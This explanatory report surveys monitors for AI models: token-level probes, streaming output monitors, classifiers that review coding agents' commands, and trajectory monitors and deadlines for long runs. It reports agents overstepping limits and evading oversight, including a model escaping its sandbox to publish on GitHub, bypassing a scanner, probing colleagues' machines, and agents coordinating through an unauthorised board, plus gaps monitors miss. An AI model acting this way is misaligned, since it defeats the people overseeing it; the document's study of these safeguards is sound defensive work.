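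The last step replaced the small model with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. For one pair of publicly available models, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe scores every token, but a single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the probe averages its scores over recent tokens (16 during training). At 50 tokens a second, 16 tokens is about a third of a second of text, so averaging slows detection slightly but reduces false alarms. If the average passes a threshold, a stronger classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the final decision.

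| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then stronger model | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger model | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system needs much less extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic that began on 1 December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

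The other gains are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But a re-tuned version of the older design refused only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and achieved one serious breach. At the previous design's rate they would have achieved fewer than two, so there were too few breaches to show that the probe made the system more secure.

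The paper's comparison of detectors also gives little information about how early they stop an answer. It used about 7,000 recorded attempts and counted an attempt as blocked if the detector flagged it at any point in the answer, even in the last sentence. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### How early a monitor can stop an answer

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, labelled the harmful words, and trained a monitor that scores each token as it appears. The monitor stops an answer once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of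 harmless ones.

The harmful answers averaged about 416 words, so 18% of an answer is about 75 words, or 100 tokens. If the monitor ran in parallel, the user would already have seen those words. A 100-token buffer like the one in the earlier example would be just long enough to hide them in a typical case, but not always.

The threshold sets how many harmful tokens the monitor waits for before it stops an answer. With a higher threshold, it stops fewer harmless answers but misses more harmful ones. At the strictest setting tested, about 84% of the answers it stopped were harmful, and it missed about 1% of harmful answers. At the most lenient, 98% of the stopped answers were harmful, but it missed 9% of harmful answers. Li and colleagues suggest a strict setting for children's services and a more lenient one for customer support.

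Training on unfinished text was essential. A model of the same size, trained only on complete answers, wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it had the full text, but 37% when Li and colleagues applied it to each answer as it grew. A developer who runs an ordinary filter on partial answers may therefore block many harmless ones and irritate users.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to forecast how harmful an answer would become. They had four language models continue the beginning of an answer four times each, then used another model to score how harmful each of the 16 results was. The monitor learned to predict the average score as its target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing harmful.

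Kavumba and colleagues tested the monitor on 813 unsafe answers. It stopped 92.6% of them by the end of the sentence that human or automated labelling had marked as unsafe, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A buffer of one sentence would therefore have kept the unsafe text off the screen in most cases, with a delay of about half a second for a 20-word sentence produced at 50 tokens a second. The monitor also wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of safe answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. When it was trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of the unsafe answers in time, but the false positive rate rose to 6.8%.

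These error rates are higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, but they come from test sets with many dangerous or deliberately confusing examples. Most real traffic is ordinary conversation, so the rates aren't a reliable estimate of how often the monitors would interrupt a typical user.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a model that produces 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. Software could hold each token until the monitor has checked it, and nobody would notice the delay. But the monitor may need to read another sentence before the harm becomes apparent. On a broader set of tests, filters that read the complete answer still did slightly better, scoring 83.6 against 81.9 for token-by-token monitoring on a 100-point scale that accounts for both misses and false alarms.

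### OpenAI's token-level monitoring

OpenAI also checks activations, though its most detailed account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), concerns agents rather than chatbot text. OpenAI says it uses activation classifiers that "run at every sampled token". These pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. This escalation resembles Anthropic's, and developers use a similar two-stage design to review coding agents' tool calls.

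The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's figure is 1%, but the two figures cover different work, because OpenAI's includes investigators that go through long records of agents' actions.

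For models in public use, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. It also warns that extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Neither statement gives the classifiers' false positive or miss rate, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

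### Harm that only the whole answer shows

Some harm does not appear in any single sentence. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines that are dangerous together. The answer may describe each one accurately but never mention the danger. A monitor cannot detect that the warning is missing until the answer ends, so a buffer helps only if it holds the whole answer. Even then, the monitor needs information about the interaction to detect the omission.

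The studies of streaming monitors hardly test such cases. In 91% of the answers Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, the first sentence was the one marked unsafe. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer in their data only if at least one of its sentences was harmful by itself, which excludes answers whose harm comes from the combination of sentences or from an omission. The strong results for early stopping therefore apply mainly to answers that are recognisably harmful early on.

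Stopping an answer early can also do damage. An answer about vaccines might begin by stating a common myth and then explain why it is false. If a monitor stops the answer after the first sentence, the user sees only the myth. A buffer that holds the whole paragraph would let the monitor check the correction too, but the user would wait a few seconds longer.

Deleting text that fails a check works only while the text is on a screen. If a chatbot's output goes straight into an email that another program sends, or becomes a command that a computer runs, the filter has to finish checking the output before releasing it, even if this makes streaming less smooth.

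## Reviewing a coding agent's actions before they run

A coding agent writes and tests software on a developer's computer. Besides editing files, it runs shell commands, which are instructions that can delete data, install programs or send files elsewhere. A command does nothing until the computer runs it, so a reviewer can stop it before it has any effect. But an agent can propose hundreds of commands in a day, so the review has to be quick and rarely wrong, or developers will look for a way around it.

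### One command under three arrangements

Anthropic keeps a log of occasions when its coding agent, Claude Code, did more than the user wanted. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

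In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the command and waits for an answer. A user who reads it closely will see that it affects the shared server and can refuse, but someone who has just approved 30 harmless commands may approve this one from habit.

In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews the command before it runs. Anthropic says the classifier would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the block, and can either delete only the local branches or ask the user what they meant.

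In bypass mode, the command runs immediately. Anyone who notices the mistake can only try to restore the branches, which depends on a colleague having another copy. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated machines.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve many prompts in a row. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

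A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve those 97. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they read at least some of what it shows them.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed.

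Fatigue explains only part of this result, because even early in a session testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Developers with their own data at risk would probably do better, though nobody has published a figure for them.

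Many developers avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic says that many of these rules allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour among OpenAI's own staff. A sizeable minority had let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run any command that begins with "python" without asking, which covers almost any program. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

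### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run straight away, and so do actions that match a rule the user has written, although auto mode ignores rules as broad as the "python" one. Edits to files inside the project also skip the review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect or undo the changes. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and requests to start another agent.

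The review begins with a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no. It is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only the last line of the instructions differs between the two stages, so the software can reuse nearly all of the filter's computation.

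This arrangement saves time because the slower review is rare. Suppose the filter takes half a second and the slower review takes five seconds. If the filter flags 8.5% of actions, the average wait is

0.5 + 0.085 × 5 ≈ 0.9 seconds,

compared with five seconds if every action went through the slower review. These two times are invented, as Anthropic has not published the real ones.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Before the agent reads the results, a separate scanner checks them for such instructions.

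The classifier therefore sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then did worse on a test of real dangerous actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

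After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to take over. If the agent is running with no user present, Claude Code ends the process. A single false alarm therefore usually means one more attempt, and the user may never know about it.

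### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

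| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter sends about 850 to a slower review, which clears about 810 and wrongly blocks the other 40. Out of the 52 overeager actions, the filter misses three or four. The slower review then wrongly clears five or six that the filter had flagged, so the full process misses about nine.

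In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but counted weak evidence as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The classifier would count the request as consent, although the user never mentioned the history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

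The 17% estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on actions that go unnoticed.

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will still be false alarms. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic has not said how common dangerous actions are.

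### Independent tests

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. Over a third of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. When the agent could not use the normal command-line tool for a clean-up, it sometimes edited the files that record the system's state and got the same result without a review.

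Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because their tasks are deliberately ambiguous and most everyday requests aren't. But ambiguity about permission also caused most of the misses in Anthropic's own sample, so the weakness seems real and the dispute is about how often it matters.

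*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the outcomes of 682 whole software jobs, each of which gave an agent an opportunity to do a particular kind of harm. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the jobs ended in harm and the agent safely finished 57.4%. With auto mode reviewing the agent's actions, 14.8% ended in harm and the agent safely finished 44.0%. That is about five fewer harmful outcomes and 13 fewer safely finished jobs per 100. The comparison is imperfect because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, and the jobs without approval ran in different software.

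The harm that auto mode missed was often invisible in the command. For example, developers use "make clean" to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in some projects it might delete the source code as well. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell whether it will.

Wu and colleagues propose using the hold to gather the missing evidence. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access and records what it changes. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model approves, the changes stand; otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. Of the 682 jobs, 6.7% ended in harm, and the agent safely finished 48.6%. The review took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the isolated run added about half a second to each approved command.

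Another comparison used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages files and 102 identical-looking tasks in which the tool is harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked the command in only 1% of the harmless versions. A program that detects the test environment or delays its damage could still get past Caper, and neither set of tasks included such a program.

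The timing of the review matters too. Another system in the comparison let each command run and then showed the agent a summary of the changes so the agent could undo them. On the 682 jobs, it did no better than having no approval, with 21.2% ending in harm. One reason is that the agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may work freely. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything outside those limits. In auto-review mode, a second Codex agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve the request.

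Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed approval, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.
- The reviewer refused seven. In four of these cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review.

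OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of a set of overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's test cases were artificial and Anthropic's were real. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may not all be false positives, since tired users may have approved some requests that deserved a refusal.

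OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It might find out where "job abc123" came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can authorise one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry, but it is shown the user's approval.

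Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, a gap similar to the one that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode. An agent can therefore delete the wrong file in the project folder without needing approval. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving harmful commands. They do not offer auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. For that risk, they recommend additional monitoring, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

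Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. The Claude result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without review. Without auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's reviewer appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

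### A stricter classifier for test environments

Anthropic uses a harsher rule when it tests its models' hacking abilities. On 30 July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It paused some evaluations and built a new classifier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the classifier, which looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. If it flags a tool call, the software blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

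Auto mode can block the agent up to 20 times before it brings in a person, but here a single flag is enough. The difference makes sense because a false alarm in an evaluation wastes a run that Anthropic can repeat, whereas a miss might let a model without its usual safeguards reach somebody else's computers. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

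Anthropic has since added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments. It had to modify that version so that training would not reward the model for avoiding detection. The company has not published error rates for either version. In earlier tests, its internal monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

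### Speed, cost and completed work

Automated review reduces interruptions. *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished sets of code changes in the morning. At Gusto, a software company, the review blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

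Each review seems to add only a short delay, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many seconds it adds. At launch, Anthropic said that auto mode might have a small effect on speed, cost and token use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the classifier's tokens. The volume of reviews can surprise customers. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, why auto-review accounted for far more activity than the models they had chosen.

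The effect on completed work is less certain. Anthropic says auto mode's users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more sets of code changes. But these users chose auto mode, and developers who rely heavily on agents are more likely both to choose it and to produce a lot of code.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's comparison of real harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some developers go back to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does so whenever he changes live systems. Serious harm may therefore be more common in manual sessions partly because developers use them for riskier work.

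### Fewer interruptions or fewer misses

The obvious objection to auto mode is that it trades safety for convenience. With only the fast filter, the classifier would have missed three or four of the 52 overeager actions instead of nine. Anthropic more than doubled the miss rate to cut false alarms from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that a strict check doesn't protect users who turn it off. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accept that OpenAI's tool for reviewing AI-written code will find somewhat fewer faults, because developers bypass checks that are slow or raise too many false alarms.

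Anthropic's figures give an idea of how many users would have to leave for the reply to hold. The fast filter alone stops 93.4% of overeager actions, and the full process stops 83%. Suppose that a share *q* of users would respond to the stricter version by turning off all checks, and that their work is as risky as everyone else's. The two versions stop equally many dangerous actions when

(1 − *q*) × 93.4% = 83%,

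which gives a *q* of about 11%. If more than one user in nine would switch off the strict version, the lenient version is safer overall.

Many users might well turn off a stricter classifier, given that a quarter of Claude Code sessions were already starting in bypass mode. But those users were avoiding prompts that made them stop and answer. A false alarm from the classifier usually just makes the agent retry once, which people may tolerate much better. Nobody has published a trial that gives users a stricter classifier and counts how many turn it off, so the claim that many would is plausible but unproven.

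It is also weaker where users have no choice. A company can set the permission mode for all its staff, and a model in one of Anthropic's evaluations can't turn off the classifier that watches it. In those settings the operator can accept many more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Even for ordinary users, the classifier can be stricter about some actions than others. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

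## Pausing an agent in the middle of a long run

A reviewer that checks one command at a time can miss harm that builds up over hours. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with a model designed for very long tasks. The company responded with a monitor that follows the whole run, pauses it if something looks wrong and asks the user whether to continue.

### An hour-long workaround

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that works by itself for long periods on difficult, open-ended problems. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of it and monitored the results.

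In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a way past the restriction and published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

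OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, since it only gave the contestants a better training method, but a confidential document would have been just as hard to take back. This was an easy case for the timing condition, because anyone who noticed the attempts and stopped the model within the hour would have prevented the publication.

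In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then found a way to continue that the scanner did not recognise. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

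### How permitted steps add up

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and the agent buys 40 items at $90 each, for a total of $3,600. Every purchase passes the check, but the company wanted to prevent spending that much overall. A limit on the running total would solve this problem, because money is easy to add up. It is harder to write a rule for an agent that reads a confidential file for a good reason, summarises it for a colleague and later shares the folder containing the summary with a supplier. Each step may look acceptable on its own, and only someone who knows that the summary came from a confidential file can tell that sharing the folder is a leak.

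Persistence makes the problem worse because it gives the agent more attempts. If a check stops a share *d* of forbidden actions and the agent makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *d*^*k*.

If a check stops 83% of forbidden actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in Anthropic's test, the chance that at least one gets through is 17% with one attempt, 43% with three and 84% with ten. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. A check may keep blocking the same action for the same reason, which lowers the risk, but an agent can also learn from each refusal what the check misses, which raises it. Someone who reads the whole run would notice ten attempts at the same forbidden action, even if the tenth looked harmless on its own.

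An agent can also go wrong without trying to get around its restrictions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, lists forgetting constraints as a typical failure in long runs. OpenAI likewise found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

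### The trajectory monitor

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its reasoning and actions in one run. Before OpenAI restored access, it retrained the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that works in four steps:

1. The monitor reads the trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user.
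2. If it finds such signs, it pauses the session.
3. It alerts the user, who can look through the agent's actions.
4. If the user decides that the alarm was false, the agent continues.

The agent pauses before the user decides what to do, so it stops even if the user is away. Suppose the monitor needs five minutes to detect a workaround that takes an hour, and the user is in a meeting for 90 minutes. If the monitor only sent an alert, the agent would finish the workaround before the user read the alert. With an automatic pause, the agent stops after five minutes and the meeting only delays the work.

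OpenAI does not say how often the monitor reads the trajectory, or whether the agent must wait for the monitor's result before acting. Rereading the whole trajectory many times can take a lot of computation. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole run after every step processes about 250 million tokens, unless the software can reuse its earlier computation. If it rereads the run only every 50 steps, it processes about five million, but the agent may take up to 50 more steps before the monitor detects a problem.

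The user's decision is also harder than approving one command. An agent that acts every ten seconds for eight hours takes 2,880 actions. At five seconds per action, the user would need four hours to read them all, so most users will rely on whatever the monitor highlights. The user also wants the task finished, which gives them a motive to believe the alarm is false.

### The replay test

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, and reran the model with the new safeguards. The company reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases.

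This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no number of sessions and no detection rate, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 50% to 99%. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model also did not necessarily attempt the same forbidden action again when a session was replayed, and a replay without any misbehaviour provides no evidence about the monitor. All the situations came from known failures, so we can learn little from the test about new ones.

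OpenAI also judged the severity of the misses itself. In one miss, the model's commands had frozen, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. These incidents caused little damage partly because the attempts failed, and someone who rated them by what the model tried to do might have called them serious.

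OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That statement covers only the redeployed model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month were running in evaluations, where OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning much less. The company also says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it has not published a false positive rate from before or after the change.

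### Runs that end by default

A monitor can pause a run only after it detects a problem. In a stronger proposal that AI safety researchers have discussed online, stopping is the default. The operator lets the agent run for a fixed period, after which the agent pauses itself. A reviewer then checks the work and either leaves the agent stopped or grants another period. If the reviewer is busy or overlooks the request, the agent stays paused. Operators can shorten the period as agents become more dangerous.

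Large projects could use two levels of agents. A managing agent might run for days at a time, and people would decide whether to renew it each time. It would give most of the work to narrower agents that run for much shorter periods, and it would decide whether to renew them.

The proposal also responds to the older worry that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more by staying on (Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*). If a goal has a deadline, the agent gains nothing by running past that deadline.

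The deadline can be part of the score that training teaches the agent to maximise. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and earns up to one point a second, or 600 points in total. If it is still on at the end, it loses 60,000 points, 100 times as much as it could have earned. Let *q* be the chance that it is still on. The expected penalty is 60,000 × *q*, while a robot that is certain to switch off gives up at most 600 points. Risking the penalty can therefore pay only if *q* is below 1%. In general, if the penalty is *C* times the most that the task can earn, an agent that maximises its score perfectly will shut down on time with a probability of at least

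1 − 1/*C*,

provided that it has some way to be sure of shutting down.

This result depends on the agent learning exactly the goal that the score describes. Training achieves this only approximately, and the agent may act on longer-term goals in situations it did not encounter in training.

An agent with a deadline still has a reason to resist being stopped early. Suppose the robot could spend two of its ten minutes protecting itself from interruption. It would lose a fifth of its working time, so the protection would be worthwhile if it otherwise expected more than a 20% chance of losing the whole run. The agent may therefore accept its scheduled end but still try to avoid a monitor that can pause it halfway, which is a good reason to keep the pause mechanism out of the agent's reach.

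Renewals create another problem. If training credits the agent for rewards it earns after a renewal, the agent learns to do whatever gets it renewed, which might include hiding mistakes from the reviewer. The proposal therefore works only if rewards from one period don't affect how the agent is trained to behave in the previous one. But an agent scored only on its own period has no incentive to leave the work in good order for the next.

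Another approach is to train agents to ignore their own effect on how long they run. Suppose plan A is worth 10 points if the run lasts one hour and 20 if it lasts two, and the two lengths are equally likely. Under plan B, the agent spends some of its time preventing a shutdown. This guarantees the second hour, but the plan is worth only 8 points for a one-hour run and 18 for a two-hour run. An agent that maximises its expected score chooses B, which is worth 18 points compared with an average of 15 for A. An agent that gives both lengths equal weight, even when a plan makes one of them more likely, chooses A, because A is worth more at either length. It is not yet known whether developers can reliably train powerful agents to reason this way.

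### Agents that care about their successors

An agent might want a task finished without caring which agent finishes it. It would have little reason to resist shutdown if it expected a successor to carry on, but it would have a reason to make sure there was one, for example by leaving instructions or starting another agent with no time limit. The penalty in the laundry example would not prevent this, because it applies only if the robot itself is still on. The default ending works only if it covers everything the run has started and the reviewer checks what the agent has left for others.

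The July incident suggests that this concern is realistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated through an unauthorised message board. The agent that started the board had a designated successor, which later coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that several agents ended their runs early after volunteering for such experiments, and that the group's projects lasted several agent "lifetimes".

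These agents were willing to give up their own runs, but the joint work continued without them. If each run had ended at its own time limit, other agents could have taken over from the notes on the board. Ending many runs together may be more effective. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. By that morning, all the main coordinators it had identified had ended their runs, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen significantly. METR attributes the fall partly to these runs ending and partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful, so the effect of stopping them is hard to isolate.

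The agents were trying to get good scores on their tasks. In its investigation, METR did not test how they would have responded to an order to stop, so the incident is not evidence that they would have resisted a shutdown.

### More effort and more rule-breaking

In the same evaluation, agents that could work for longer were more likely to break the rules. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used the message board more often at higher reasoning effort, which let them produce more text while thinking about a task. OpenAI gave the agents a range of allowances for this text, some far beyond what its products offer. The report charts the trend but does not state the rates.

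Task difficulty also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task and a large allowance can't succeed by permitted means and has plenty of time to try forbidden ones.

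This supports limiting long runs, but the limit should probably count tokens or actions as well as hours, since a fast agent can do a lot of reasoning in a short time. A checkpoint after repeated failure might work even better, because it would pause stuck agents and let productive ones continue. But a very hard problem can look like an impossible one. An agent working on an unsolved conjecture may fail hundreds of times before it succeeds, and a strict limit would have stopped it. Pausing such a run does less damage than ending it, as long as the agent can resume.

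### Saved state and rollback

To resume a paused run, the software needs a saved state. The simplest part to save is the text the model has read and written, since the model can continue from the same text a day later. Long runs also depend on files, programs that are still running, and logins to other services. Saving these lets the agent resume but does not undo its actions. A rollback can reverse changes only to things the operator controls.

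| Part of the run | After a pause | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's text record | Continues from the saved copy | Loses everything after the earlier copy |
| Files in its workspace | Stay as they were, unless someone else edits them | Return to the earlier version, if a copy exists |
| Programs it has started | May keep running or time out | Usually need a restart |
| Logins and permissions | May expire | Stay valid until someone revokes them |
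| Messages, payments and publications | Have already taken effect | Remain in effect |

The table's last row shows why the pause has to come before the damaging action. In an example METR describes from the July incident, resetting an agent would have returned its memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board, where other agents could still act on them. A reset would also have removed recent activity from the agent's record, so an operator who wants to investigate should save a separate copy first.

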